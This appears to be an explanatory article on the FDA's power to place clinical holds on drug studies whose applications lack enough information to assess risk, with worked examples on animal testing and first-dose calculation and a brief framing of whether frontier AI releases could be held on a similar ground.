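# Insufficient Information to Assess Risk as a Ground for FDA Clinical Holds, and Whether an AI Release Could Be Held on the Same Ground

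## How a drug study starts in the United States and how FDA can stop it

A clinical hold is an order from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that delays a proposed study of a drug in people or suspends one under way. FDA can issue the order without finding that the drug is dangerous. Under its regulations, one ground for a hold is that the file on the drug does not contain enough information to assess the risks to the people who would take it. That ground is especially important because most drug studies in the United States do not need explicit approval from FDA and start unless it steps in.

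### Why testing an unapproved drug requires an exemption

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, excerpted in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), forbids anyone to introduce a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application for it. Approval depends on studies in people, which usually involve doctors in several states, so the ban alone would block the research a company needs to get approval.

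FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application* explains that the party responsible for a study obtains a research exemption by sending FDA an investigational new drug application, or IND. The IND is formally a request to ship an unapproved drug, but it consists mostly of evidence covering animal studies, manufacturing and the plan for the human study. FDA reads it to judge whether participants would face unreasonable risk.

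FDA's regulations on drug studies, in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, define a sponsor as whoever takes responsibility for a study and initiates it. A sponsor can be a drug company, a university, a government agency or a single person. Investigators, generally physicians, give the drug to participants. A physician who both initiates and runs a study is a sponsor-investigator. FDA addresses a hold to the sponsor, who has to deal with whatever caused it.

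A doctor does not need an IND to prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved purpose in ordinary practice. Some studies of drugs already on the market are also exempt if they meet certain conditions, including that they do not significantly increase the drug's risks.

The regulations describe three phases of study for a previously untested drug, which generally run in sequence but may overlap. Phase 1 includes the first use in humans. It typically involves 20 to 80 closely monitored patients or healthy volunteers, and investigators use it to learn how the body processes the drug and what side effects appear as the dose rises. In Phase 2, investigators give the drug to patients who have the disease it is meant to treat, usually no more than several hundred, to find out whether it works and what its common short-term risks are. Phase 3 enrolls several hundred to several thousand people and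 provides the further evidence FDA needs to weigh the drug's benefits against its risks.

In Phase 1, FDA's review concentrates on the safety of participants. In Phases 2 and 3, FDA also considers whether the study is scientifically sound enough to produce the data that approval will require.

### The 30-day default

An IND goes into effect 30 days after FDA receives it, or sooner if FDA clears the study early, unless FDA notifies the sponsor of a hold. Until the IND is in effect, no investigator may give the drug to a participant. After that, the study may begin even if FDA has told the sponsor nothing about the merits of the IND.

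The regulations reverse this default for emergency studies that enroll patients without the usual informed consent. These studies may not begin until FDA authorizes them in writing, so FDA can block them by not responding, which it cannot do with ordinary studies.

FDA cannot stop a study just by asking questions. It may write to a sponsor at any time about weaknesses in the IND or about FDA's need for more data, but the message is only advice unless a hold order comes with it. Without a hold order, the sponsor does not have to change the study or even reply. Only a hold makes providing the information a condition of going ahead. FDA guidance to applicants therefore describes two outcomes for an IND: the study proceeds, or FDA places it on hold.

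FDA has only 30 days to review the technical file, and part of that time goes to exchanges with the sponsor. *SOPP 8201* (2026), the staff procedure of FDA's center for biological products such as vaccines and gene therapies, sets day 21 as the target for sending requests for further information, where resources allow. Reviewers must give their recommendation to the director of the responsible division, who makes the decision, at least two business days before the deadline. If day 30 falls on a weekend, staff contact the sponsor on the Friday before.

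For many sponsors, the 30-day review is a small part of the wait. In April 2026 FDA's then commissioner, Martin Makary, gave the average time from a first request for FDA's advice before filing to the go-ahead as about 380 days in the United States and 220 in China, according to a law firm's briefing, Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026). FDA (2026) responded in September with a pilot program that pairs drug companies with research institutions and lets FDA review parts of an IND as they become ready, in the hope of fixing problems that would otherwise lead to a hold. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* describes the plan as less about speeding up the 30-day review than about rethinking what comes before it.

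According to Cooley's description of the June proposal, the pilot would leave FDA's power to impose holds intact. Some members of Congress want to go further and test a system like Australia's, where certain trials can go ahead after a streamlined notification. As of July 2026, those ideas were drafts and committee recommendations without legal force.

### The grounds for a hold

FDA wrote its hold procedures into the regulations in 1987 and has amended them several times since. In the notice that accompanied the 1987 rules, *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, FDA reported that several commenters supported codifying the procedures, while a number objected to the proposed grounds for a hold.

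Under the current text, FDA may hold a Phase 1 study if it finds any of the following:

- Participants face, or would face, an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury. This is the unreasonable-risk ground.
- The investigators named in the IND do not have the scientific training and experience to conduct the study.
- The investigator brochure, a document that informs investigators about the drug and its risks, is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
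- The IND does not contain enough of the required information to assess the risks to participants. This is the insufficient-information ground.
- The drug is for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, and the study shuts out men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or their offspring. The regulations make exceptions, for instance where another study open to the excluded group is already running.

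All five grounds also apply to Phases 2 and 3. In keeping with FDA's wider task in those phases, the regulations add a sixth ground, that the plan for the study is clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives. FDA can therefore stop a Phase 2 study that is safe but cannot meet its objectives, whereas poor design alone is not a ground for holding a Phase 1 study.

Other grounds for a hold apply to special cases, such as treatment with an unapproved drug outside an ordinary trial. FDA can also hold a loosely designed study that is drawing participants away from a well-controlled one.

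FDA may impose a hold on these grounds but does not have to, even when a file is deficient. *Clinical Hold Decision*, an archived handbook page from FDA's drug center (CDER), condenses the safety grounds into a single test. The center uses a hold when it "does not believe, or cannot confirm" that the study can go ahead without unreasonable risk. "Cannot confirm" covers the case where FDA has not concluded that the drug is dangerous but cannot rule it out.

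### What a hold does to the people in a study

If the study has not begun, no participant may receive the drug. If it is under way, the sponsor may not recruit new participants and put them on the drug. Patients already taking it should stop unless FDA specifically allows them to continue for their safety. This exception matters for seriously ill patients who appear to be benefiting, because stopping a drug can also carry risks.

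A full hold delays or suspends all the studies under an IND. A partial hold stops only part of the work, such as one study or one part of a study. *Responding to a Clinical Hold*, advice for drug developers from NIH, the US government's medical research agency, describes a common type of partial hold in which patients already enrolled may keep receiving the drug while new enrollment stops. NIH urges sponsors to find out quickly which kind of hold they have, because interrupting dosing also interrupts the data.

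### From first contact to release

When FDA sees a deficiency that might justify a hold, the regulations require it to try to resolve the matter with the sponsor first, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. Under the biologics center's procedure, staff may also impose a hold without that discussion if they cannot reach the sponsor, or if the sponsor has already halted the study for safety reasons and is investigating.

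If the discussion fails, FDA tells the sponsor of the hold by telephone, email or another quick means, identifying the affected studies and briefly explaining the reasons for the hold. FDA must then send a written explanation, the hold letter, as soon as possible and within 30 days. Under the biologics center's procedure, the letter states the specific reasons for the hold and the steps the sponsor should take to address them. It may also include comments on other matters, but staff must clearly mark these as separate so that the sponsor can tell which issues are holding up the study.

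The sponsor then prepares its response. A revised plan or a fuller explanation is sometimes enough, but the sponsor sometimes has to do new laboratory work, which can take far longer than any of FDA's deadlines. A response is complete if it addresses every issue in the hold letter well enough for FDA to make a decision. FDA must reply to a complete response in writing within 30 days and give its reasons.

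An incomplete response does not start that period. *MAPP 6030.1* (2018), the FDA drug center's manual on holds, gives staff 14 days to tell the sponsor that something is missing, while the biologics center allows up to 30.

FDA's reply either lifts the hold, in whole or in part, or continues it. FDA can continue the hold because of the original deficiencies or because of new ones that reviewers found in the sponsor's response. Before a hold, the sponsor may begin the study if 30 days pass without word from FDA, but once a hold is in place, the sponsor must wait until the agency says the study may proceed, even if FDA misses its deadline to reply.

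In the slowest case the rules allow, FDA imposes the hold on day 30, sends the letter on day 60 and takes another 30 days to review the sponsor's response, for a total of 90 days. This does not include the time the sponsor takes to respond, for which the regulations set no deadline.

A sponsor that disagrees with the hold can ask FDA to reconsider through procedures within the agency. The sponsor first raises scientific disputes with the officials responsible for the review, and may suggest that FDA consult outside experts. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* also directs sponsors to the agency's ombudsman, an official who handles disputes over process.

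A hold leaves the IND in place, but a long one can lead to termination. Once all the studies under an IND have been on hold for a year, FDA may declare the IND inactive, and after five years of inactivity FDA may terminate it. Before terminating an IND, FDA must ordinarily propose the termination in writing, give the sponsor 30 days to respond and, if it rejects the response, offer a hearing. The regulations provide no such hearing for a hold, so FDA can stop a study quickly and resolve the dispute afterwards.

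### The same question for AI models

AI developers also test their products before release, and their tests can leave serious risks unassessed. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, including whether it could help someone cause serious harm. A release hold is a government order that delays or suspends a model's release, under an existing or proposed power. The question is whether a government could justifiably impose a release hold on a frontier model because its capability evaluations are missing or incomplete, without first showing that the model is dangerous.

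## What the insufficient-information ground says and how it differs from a finding of danger

When FDA holds a study for unreasonable risk, it makes a finding about the danger to participants, but when it holds one for insufficient information, the finding is about what the IND contains. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) allows FDA to hold a study if the IND "does not contain sufficient information required under § 312 ...". Section 312.23 lists what an IND must include, and "subjects" means participants.

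### The wording of the ground

FDA looks at what the IND contains, so results that the sponsor has but did not submit do not count. A sponsor can fill a gap by citing material that FDA already has, but if someone else submitted it, the Code of Federal Regulations requires that person's written authorization.

FDA has no fixed list of tests that makes information "sufficient." The amount required depends on factors such as how novel the drug is, how much researchers have already studied it, its known or suspected risks, and the phase of the study. Before FDA issued the 1987 regulations, several commenters asked for specific requirements. One wanted sponsors to test every new drug in at least two animal species before giving it to people. FDA declined because it thought the science was too complex and fast-moving for a regulation to specify tests in detail. It left the matter to guidelines.

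The phrase "required under § 312.23" seems to limit FDA to the information listed in that section, which includes the study plans, the drug's chemistry and manufacture, animal and laboratory studies, and any previous use in people. The section also lists items that have little to do with risk, such as a table of contents. An IND without a table of contents breaks the rules, but the omission would not justify a hold on this ground because FDA can still assess the danger to participants.

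The list is also open-ended, because its last item is any other relevant information that FDA requests and needs for its review. FDA's website summary of the grounds replaces "required under § 312.23" with "needed", which drops the link to the list. The difference is small in practice because FDA can request more information, but the regulation is the binding text, so a sponsor could still argue that a missing item is neither on the list nor something FDA requested.

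Sponsors can ask FDA to waive a requirement, for example because they cannot meet it. Before granting a waiver, FDA must find that going without the information would not pose a significant and unreasonable risk to participants. A sponsor that cannot run a particular test must therefore still give FDA another basis for judging the risk.

The words "to assess" refer to FDA's own assessment. The sponsor must first judge the study reasonably safe, and the IND must include the animal and laboratory evidence for that conclusion and name the people who reached it. But FDA does not have to accept their conclusion. For each toxicity study that mainly supports the safety of the proposed trial, the sponsor must submit a full table of the data. In the 1980s, many commenters objected that summaries would be enough. FDA replied that averages can hide how strongly some animals reacted, and that reviewers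 cannot use averages to compare the different effects in a single animal.

A sponsor can meet this requirement even if its drug is very dangerous. If the sponsor has thoroughly documented that the proposed dose destroys the liver, FDA has enough information to assess the risk and would instead hold the study on the unreasonable-risk ground.

Finally, the ground concerns risks to participants in the proposed studies, including any in a comparison group, and not risks to future patients. The same file can therefore contain enough information for one study but not for another. FDA's *Proposed New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1983), which first set out the ground, gives the example of a sponsor that plans a six-month trial when no earlier trial has lasted more than one month. The sponsor would have to cite the animal studies that support the longer treatment.

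The word "proposed" makes it unclear whether the ground also covers studies already under way. The regulation's opening words allow FDA to hold a "proposed or ongoing" study on any of the Phase 1 grounds, and CDER's archived handbook describes stopping ongoing trials after reviewing new safety reports or changes to the study plan. The most natural reading is that FDA can also use the ground when new findings leave it unable to assess the risk of the remaining doses.

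### Where FDA gets the authority

The ground is part of a regulation, so FDA needs authority from Congress to use it. Section 355 of title 21 of the U.S. Code bans the sale of new drugs without approval, and its subsection (i) exempts research. In 1962 Congress amended that subsection to let the government make the exemption conditional on reports of animal and other preclinical tests "adequate to justify the proposed clinical testing" and impose "other conditions relating to the protection of the public health".

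When it issued the 1987 regulations, FDA argued that the conditions Congress had named were only examples and that the agency could add others. FDA was defending its rules on investigators' records, but the argument applies equally to holds, which the statute did not then mention.

Congress added clinical holds to the statute through the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997. Under subsection (i) as amended, a study may begin without explicit approval 30 days after FDA receives a submission, but only if the submission includes "adequate reports of basic information" necessary to assess the drug's safety for use in the study. The applicant must certify that the reports are accurate.

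The amended subsection gives FDA two bases for a hold. One is that the drug poses an unreasonable risk to participants' safety, taking into account the investigators' qualifications, what is known about the drug, the study's design, the disease and the participants' health. The other is "such other reasons as the Secretary may by regulation establish". The Secretary is the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes FDA. Congress included any reasons established by regulation before November 21, 1997, the date of the act.

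That clause covers the insufficient-information ground, which FDA proposed in 1983 and adopted in 1987. This ground is fourth on the list, and the word "or" still comes before it because it was the last ground until FDA added a fifth in 2000.

Congress therefore preserved the ground without naming it in the statute. FDA could narrow or repeal the ground through a new regulation, but only Congress could remove unreasonable risk as a statutory basis for a hold. The statute also requires FDA to specify the basis for each hold, including the particular information it relied on. When evidence is missing, FDA can meet this requirement by identifying what the sponsor submitted and explaining why it falls short.

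### Unknown risk and shown risk

The unreasonable-risk ground requires FDA to find that a study's risk to participants is higher than would be reasonable. How much risk is reasonable depends partly on what participants stand to gain, since FDA's 1983 notice described an unreasonable risk as one "without commensurate benefit to the subject". The insufficient-information ground requires FDA to find that the IND does not contain enough information to assess the risk.

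The regulations set no numerical limit, but an invented one makes the difference clearer. Suppose that a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious liver injury is the most that would be reasonable in a certain study:

- If the evidence puts the chance between 1 in 50 and 1 in 20, FDA can find the risk unreasonable even though it does not know the exact figure.
- If the evidence puts it between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, the study is acceptable on this point, and a more precise estimate would not change the decision.
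- If the evidence is compatible with anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20, FDA cannot tell whether the risk is acceptable.

The insufficient-information ground applies when a file does not contain enough information for FDA to tell how dangerous a study is. An ordinary study may start after 30 days unless FDA intervenes, so without this separate ground FDA would have to let such a study start. Whether uncertainty should count against starting a study is a question of justification that the wording of the rule cannot settle.

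A hold for missing information is therefore not evidence that a drug is dangerous. FDA could lift the hold if the missing study showed that the drug was safe, or continue it on the unreasonable-risk ground if the study revealed a serious danger.

The sponsor's options also differ. The sponsor can overcome a finding of danger by lowering the dose, excluding vulnerable participants or disputing FDA's reading of the evidence. It can overcome a finding of insufficient information by supplying the missing data, persuading FDA that the existing data are enough, or shortening the study until the existing data cover it.

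FDA has not always distinguished missing information from a finding of danger. In the body of the 1983 notice, FDA said it stops a study if it is concerned about the drug's safety or needs more information to assess that safety. But in the notice's list of highlights, it described Phase 1 holds as limited to cases of unreasonable and significant risk, and it repeated that description in 1987. Taken literally, the description would rule out a hold based on missing information alone. It is more likely a loose summary, since it also omits unqualified investigators and faulty brochures, which the regulation lists as separate grounds.

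FDA can also combine the two findings in a single case. FDAnews' *FDA Says Oeyama-Moto Violated Clinical Hold* (2016) reports on a letter in which FDA accused an organization of giving a drug to six patients in May 2014 despite a hold. FDA had imposed the hold because the trial posed an "unreasonable and significant risk", which it attributed partly to a lack of information to assess the risk. The argument is that exposing people to an unassessed risk is itself unreasonable. Because insufficient information is also a separate ground for a hold, FDA does not have to make that argument each time.

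### Later phases and termination

The Code of Federal Regulations uses the same wording for Phases 2 and 3, for studies without a rigorous design, and for emergency research without the usual informed consent. However, the amount of information a sponsor must submit depends partly on the phase of development, and it often changes between phases. Later studies generally enroll more people and may treat them for longer.

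FDA can also propose to terminate an IND for lack of information. eCFR's *Termination* lists almost the same ground, but refers to assessing "the safety to subjects" instead of the risks to them, which probably makes no practical difference. A hold for missing information takes effect at once, whereas a termination for the same reason normally has to wait for the sponsor's response and any hearing. FDA can skip those steps only if continuing the study presents "an immediate and substantial danger to the health of individuals", and missing information alone does not meet that standard.

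In 1983 FDA described a hold as a temporary measure until the sponsor resolves the problem, and termination as more final. The agency said it would generally not terminate an IND if the research had any real prospect of continuing. A sponsor that can still run the missing test should therefore expect a hold rather than termination.

### Incomplete brochures, poor designs and refused approvals

Three other FDA powers also deal with inadequate information or research, but each answers a different question from the insufficient-information ground.

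Suppose a sponsor gives FDA a full report of seizures in rats but leaves the seizures out of the investigator brochure. FDA can assess the risk, but the investigators do not know what to watch for. FDA could hold the study because of the omission, and the sponsor could fix the problem by adding the seizures to the brochure. If instead the brochure accurately describes the little that is known about a drug, but the IND contains too little information for FDA to assess the risk, rewriting the brochure would not help.

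FDA can impose a hold for poor design only in Phases 2 and 3. This ground concerns what the study will reveal, so it can apply even when the study's risks are well understood. In 1987 FDA reasoned that such a hold spares participants from taking risks in research with no scientific or regulatory value. It exempted Phase 1, noting that about 80 percent of early investigations never lead to a marketing application and that perfecting their design would therefore not justify the expense. A Phase 1 design flaw can still lead to a hold if it affects safety. FDA's examples of reasons for a hold include a plan to dose all participants at the same time when the drug could well cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction.

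The closest parallel is FDA's refusal of marketing approval. Under section 355(d), FDA must refuse approval if it has "insufficient information to determine whether such drug is safe" under the conditions in the proposed labeling. This standard concerns the safety of everyone who would use the drug once it is on sale, so the evidence must include full reports of studies in people. A first study in people cannot meet it, because the study's purpose is to begin collecting that evidence.

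The default is also different. Under the U.S. Code, a company with an incomplete application stays off the market even if FDA does nothing, but an ordinary study can go ahead unless FDA notices the gap and acts within 30 days.

### How much FDA has to show

Several commenters on the 1983 proposal objected that FDA should not stop studies based on its own views of their scientific flaws. In its 1987 reply, FDA kept deficient design as a ground for a hold but pointed to the requirement that a study be "clearly deficient". It explained that this wording "intentionally places a substantial burden on FDA" and prevents holds for trivial or easily correctable flaws. Similarly, it explained that a brochure must be "materially incomplete" to justify a hold because some omissions hardly matter.

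The insufficient-information ground contains neither "clearly" nor "materially", and FDA does not discuss the ground in any of its published replies on the hold provisions. On the wording alone, FDA has less to prove than for a hold based on design. That fits the reasoning behind the rules, because FDA was willing to leave Phase 1 design, but not participants' safety, to sponsors.

FDA also rejected two proposals for more general limits on holds. One commenter argued that FDA should not interrupt a planned study without a well-founded concern for participants' safety, which would have ruled out many holds for missing information. Another wanted holds to wait until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals, unless participants' safety and rights required an immediate hold. FDA argued that reviewers have little time and that the procedures have to be flexible. As a result, a hold for missing information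 can take effect as quickly as one for a known danger.

FDA must still find that the missing information matters to the assessment of risk, which means connecting the gap to a possible harm in the particular study. Wanting to know more is not enough, because extra information could be interesting without affecting the assessment. FDA must also specify the basis for the hold, and a sponsor can challenge its reasoning in court, as the drug company Vanda did over a hold on its drug tradipitant.

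FDA therefore has to explain why it cannot assess the risk, but it does not have to show that the risk is high. If the sponsor later asks FDA to lift the hold, the statute requires the request to include enough information to support it.

Because this burden is lighter, a reviewer who dislikes a Phase 1 study's design could try to keep it on hold by asking for more and more safety data. That would get around FDA's narrower criteria, which no longer let reviewers stop Phase 1 studies for weak design or rationale alone. In 1983 FDA estimated that the criteria would reduce commercial INDs on hold by about 30 percent, mainly because of that limit. The best protection in the text against this loophole is the requirement that the information be necessary to assess the risks to participants.

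### Four test cases

The definition is clearest when nobody has gathered the data. Suppose a sponsor wants to give patients a drug every day for six months but has only tested it in animals for four weeks. The animals stayed healthy, so the file contains no sign of danger, but it also has no data on longer treatment. FDA's examples include animal data that do not support the dose, route or duration of the proposed trial. The insufficient-information ground applies here, and the unreasonable-risk ground does not unless FDA has another reason to expect harm.

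If the sponsor ran a six-month animal study and withheld the results, the IND has the same gap, and FDA can impose a hold without proving why the results are missing. If FDA learns that the study exists, it may also propose to terminate the IND. According to the eCFR, FDA may do this when an IND omits required material information or contains an untrue statement of a material fact.

However, the ground is of little use against a sponsor that hides its data well. If a sponsor submits a reassuring six-month study and conceals a second one in which animals died, the file may look complete. FDA can act only on gaps it can see, so it also depends on the sponsor's certification and on penalties for dishonesty.

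Unreliable data are harder to classify because the IND contains a study, but FDA may be unable to learn much from it. Sponsors must disclose whether their laboratory studies followed official standards of good laboratory practice and explain any departure. A departure does not automatically make a study worthless. But FDA gives the example of a sponsor that relies on poor-quality toxicity studies with hard-to-interpret results and a warning sign that nobody has adequately investigated. The ground fits this case because the sponsor has provided information, but not "sufficient" information.

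In guidance on investigator misconduct, FDA describes using the unreasonable-risk ground when it has credible evidence that an investigator submitted false information or seriously violated the rules on trials. The main concern is the safety of people in the care of an investigator who may be dishonest or careless. If the false data came from an animal laboratory and no investigator had done anything wrong, the insufficient-information ground would fit better.

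An ambiguous warning sign can fall under either ground. FDA may place a hold because a drug's impurities indicate a potential health hazard, which is a finding of danger. It may also do so because the sponsor has not defined the impurities well enough for FDA to assess the hazard, which is a lack of information. Some evidence may support both grounds. If three of 20 dogs given a drug develop abnormal heart rhythms, the drug might be responsible, or the dogs might already have had a heart condition. The result raises the estimated likelihood of harm and also leaves FDA less sure how large the risk is.

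The regulations do not require FDA to choose a single ground in such a case. How much information an IND must contain depends partly on the suspected risks, so the abnormal rhythms also raise the standard the sponsor has to meet. A file that was sufficient before the dogs became ill may be insufficient afterwards, even though it contains more data.

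## How much information is enough

An IND contains enough information when FDA can use it to judge the risks of the particular study the sponsor has proposed. The regulations list the topics the sponsor must cover, and FDA guidance recommends specific tests, but neither sets an amount of information that is enough for every drug.

### What an IND must cover

Under the regulations in the eCFR, the sponsor must submit a protocol, or plan, for each study. It describes who can take part, how much of the drug they will receive and for how long, and how investigators will watch for harm. A Phase 1 protocol can be little more than an outline, but it must detail anything critical to safety, such as monitoring vital signs and blood chemistry. Protocols for Phases 2 and 3 must describe every aspect of the study.

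The manufacturing section describes what the drug consists of, who makes it and how, and how the sponsor checks its identity, strength, quality and purity. These details matter for safety because the results of animal studies apply to people only if people receive essentially the same substance. The sponsor must also show that the drug will remain stable throughout the study. A study of a few days needs only limited stability data, and FDA does not expect final specifications until the end of development.

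The pharmacology and toxicology section covers what the drug does in the body, how the body absorbs and removes it, and what harm it causes in animals and laboratory tests. Depending on the drug and the phase, the section can include studies of single doses, long-term dosing and effects on reproduction. A drug that people will inhale or put in their eyes may need special tests for that route.

If people have already taken the drug, the sponsor must summarize what happened to them and give details of anything relevant to safety. It must also name any country that has withdrawn the drug from sale for reasons that might involve safety or effectiveness. For a combination of drugs, the sponsor must generally provide this history for each component.

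Sponsors must submit additional information for some drugs. For a drug with potential for abuse, the sponsor must describe the relevant studies in people and animals. For a radioactive drug, it must supply "sufficient data" for a reasonable calculation of the radiation dose to the whole body and to critical organs. The regulation treats the data as sufficient if they make that calculation possible, and does not specify how many tests are needed.

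The same approach applies to the rest of the list. Under the regulations, sponsors should use "considerable discretion" in deciding what each section contains, and the kind, length and scope of animal tests vary with the length and nature of the human study.

### How long animal studies should run

The most detailed recommendations come from the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies in the European Union, Japan and the United States agree on common technical standards. FDA's *M3(R2) Nonclinical Safety Studies for the Conduct of Human Clinical Trials* (2010) is the US version of the ICH guidance on the timing of safety tests. It recommends repeated-dose toxicity studies in two species of mammal, a rodent such as the rat and a non-rodent such as the dog.

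| Length of the human study | Minimum rodent study | Minimum non-rodent study |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 2 weeks to 6 months | Same as the human study | Same as the human study |
| More than 6 months | 6 months | 9 months |

A sponsor that wants to treat people for six months would therefore need six months of data from each species. For any longer human study, the recommended minimum is six months in rodents and nine months in non-rodents, so a two-year human study does not need a two-year toxicity study.

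The guidance makes exceptions. A sponsor can sometimes start a long study with only three months of animal data, as long as it supplies the longer-term results before any participant takes the drug for more than three months. Six months of non-rodent data can be enough for a drug people take only occasionally, such as a migraine treatment, or for patients who do not have long to live. The European Union accepts six months in non-rodents more generally. This difference shows that nine months is a judgment about how much evidence is worth collecting, and regulators with the same scientific literature can disagree about it.

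The amount of testing also depends on the dose. In one kind of exploratory study, each participant receives no more than 100 micrograms of the drug in total. That amount must also be no more than a hundredth of the dose that caused no harm in animals, and no more than a hundredth of the dose that has a pharmacological effect. For such a study, the guidance recommends a single-dose toxicity study in one species and does not recommend tests for genetic damage. A study that gives people ordinary doses for two weeks would generally need toxicity studies in two species and at least two kinds of test for genetic damage.

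The amount of evidence needed also depends on the participants. If they have a serious or life-threatening disease with no effective treatment, sponsors may be able to shorten, postpone or omit particular animal studies. Other groups require more evidence. When a drug is mainly for children and earlier animal studies suggest that it could interfere with development, long-term tests that start in young animals can be appropriate. For conditions such as depression, where patients are more likely to take an overdose, sponsors may need to study the effects of large single doses earlier than usual.

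### Why the guidance is not binding

M3(R2) opens with a notice that it does not bind FDA or the public, and that a sponsor may use another approach if that approach satisfies the statute and regulations. FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials for Therapeutics* (2005) explains that "should" in a guidance document means "suggested or recommended, but not required".

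A regulation creates legal duties, and FDA normally has to propose it and consider public comments before it takes effect. Guidance describes the agency's current thinking and cannot impose new legal requirements. FDA issues it under a separate regulation on good guidance practices, which FDA (2005) cited when it announced the starting-dose document. That process makes guidance easier to revise as the science changes.

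FDA therefore cannot impose a hold merely because a study is shorter than recommended. It must explain why the shorter study leaves it unable to assess the risk, an issue that arose when it demanded a nine-month animal study from Vanda. Following every recommendation doesn't entitle a sponsor to proceed either, because FDA may have a reason to want more information about that particular drug.

Guidance probably influences sponsors more than its legal status suggests. A sponsor that disagrees with a recommendation has to persuade reviewers within 30 days or accept a delay, and running the recommended study may be easier than arguing.

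### Calculating a first dose

FDA's method for choosing a first dose shows how it turns animal data into a judgment about people. Suppose a company wants to test a new pill in healthy adults. Its toxicity studies found a no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL) of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg) in rats and 10 mg/kg in dogs. The NOAEL is the highest dose tested that did not significantly increase adverse effects compared with a control group.

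The next step is to convert each animal dose into a human equivalent. Small animals generally tolerate more of a drug per kilogram than large ones, so matching doses by weight alone could give people too much. Studies of cancer drugs in the 1960s and 1970 found that toxic doses in animals corresponded to the highest tolerable doses in people when researchers expressed both per square meter of body surface. Later analyses of the same drugs found that a slightly different scaling fit better. FDA kept the body-surface method partly because it gives a lower, safer starting dose.

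Each species has a standard factor for turning a dose per kilogram into a dose per square meter. The factor is 6 for rats, 20 for dogs and 37 for adult humans:

- In rats, 50 × 6 = 300 mg per square meter, and 300 ÷ 37 gives a human equivalent dose of about 8.1 mg/kg.
- In dogs, 10 × 20 = 200 mg per square meter, and 200 ÷ 37 gives about 5.4 mg/kg.

Measured by weight, the rats tolerated five times as much as the dogs, but the human equivalents differ only by half. (FDA also provides rounded divisors for doing the conversion in one step, which give about 5.6 mg/kg for the dogs.)

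FDA uses the lower figure unless there is evidence that one species better predicts effects in humans. It then divides that figure by a safety factor, normally 10, which gives 0.54 mg/kg. The maximum recommended first dose for a 60 kg adult is therefore about 32 mg.

The safety factor is there in case people are more sensitive than the animals, or the drug causes harm that animal studies cannot easily detect. FDA describes 10 as a historically accepted value and says the size of any adjustment is largely a matter of judgment. A higher factor may be appropriate if the harm in animals was severe, irreversible or hard to monitor, or if some animals died without explanation. Doubling the factor to 20 would cut the first dose in this example to about 16 mg. A factor below 10 may be reasonable if the drug belongs to a well-understood class, or if the animals took it for longer than people will.

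FDA also suggests comparing the result with the dose at which the drug begins to have its intended effect. With a drug that prevents blood clots, for instance, too much of the intended effect can be dangerous, so the first dose may need to be lower than the calculated one.

### What FDA cannot judge when an input is missing

If the company had not studied dogs, the calculation would use the rats' 8.1 mg/kg and give a first dose of about 49 mg. Leaving out the dog study would raise the recommended dose by half without any new evidence that the drug is safer. FDA could not judge whether another species is more sensitive than the rat. The formula would still produce a dose, so a reviewer has to notice that the dog study is missing.

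A dog study might also fail to identify a harmless dose. Suppose that 10 mg/kg was the lowest dose the company tested and that it made the dogs ill. The formula would again give 32 mg, but the calculation would now start from a toxic dose. FDA would not know how far the dose has to fall before the harm stops, so it would not know whether dividing by 10 is enough.

The conversion factors are standard, so the company does not have to measure them, but it needs reason to believe that they suit the drug. They do not suit a skin cream that causes harm only where people apply it, and FDA recommends comparing the amount of drug per area of skin instead. For some other drugs, FDA accepts direct scaling by weight, which would turn the dogs' 10 mg/kg into a first dose of 60 mg for the pill in the example. The pill does not qualify, because one condition is that the harmless dose per kilogram is similar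 across species, and here the doses are 50 and 10 mg/kg. Without a sound basis for the conversion, FDA cannot tell what human dose corresponds to the one the dogs tolerated.

Now suppose the company reports both NOAELs but does not describe what happened at higher doses. FDA can calculate 32 mg but cannot judge whether a safety factor of 10 is adequate or whether doctors would detect harm in time. Liver damage that appears early in blood tests and then heals calls for less caution than permanent nerve damage that gives no warning.

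The formula does not include the length of the animal studies. If the animals took the drug for two weeks and people will take it for three months, 32 mg may still be a reasonable first dose. But FDA has no basis for judging the effects of taking the drug every day for two or three months, during which it could build up in the body or gradually damage an organ.

Other omissions can prevent FDA from assessing risk even when the toxicity data are complete. Without manufacturing data, FDA cannot tell whether a 32 mg pill contains 32 mg, or whether it contains an impurity that the animals never received. If the protocol does not state a planned maximum dose, FDA can assess the first dose but not later ones. In this example, any dose above about 324 mg would exceed the human equivalent of the highest dose that was harmless in dogs.

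A company has no earlier human experience to report for a drug that nobody has taken. But if patients abroad have used a drug and some developed severe headaches, their reports could reveal a problem that animal studies would probably miss, because animals cannot describe pain. If the company left those reports out, FDA could not assess the risk of headaches from the animal data.

Some of these gaps are much easier to fill than others. The company could add a maximum dose to the protocol in an afternoon, but a three-month dog study takes at least three months. While that study runs, the company could start with a two-week human study.

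### How the accepted tests are changing

For decades the statute named animal tests among the evidence a sponsor had to provide before testing a drug in people. In December 2022 Congress replaced that wording with "nonclinical tests". According to Center for a Humane Economy (2023), a campaign group that urged FDA to put the new definition into its regulations, the term covers animal tests as well as tests on cells, computer models and organ chips, which are small devices that use living cells to imitate part of an organ.

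*Senators Marshall, Booker Introduce the FDA Modernization Act 3.0*, from Senator Marshall's office, describes the 2022 law as removing a requirement for animal testing. This accurately reflects the law's wording, but sponsors must still submit tests adequate to justify the human study, and they may need animals if no other method can supply the necessary evidence.

In April 2025 FDA announced a plan to reduce animal testing, starting with monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made proteins that bind to a specific target. The plan included a pilot program in which selected developers would rely mainly on non-animal tests. Antibodies are a sensible place to start because many bind strongly to human proteins but weakly, if at all, to the equivalent proteins in common laboratory animals, so an animal may show no ill effects only because the drug does not work in that species.

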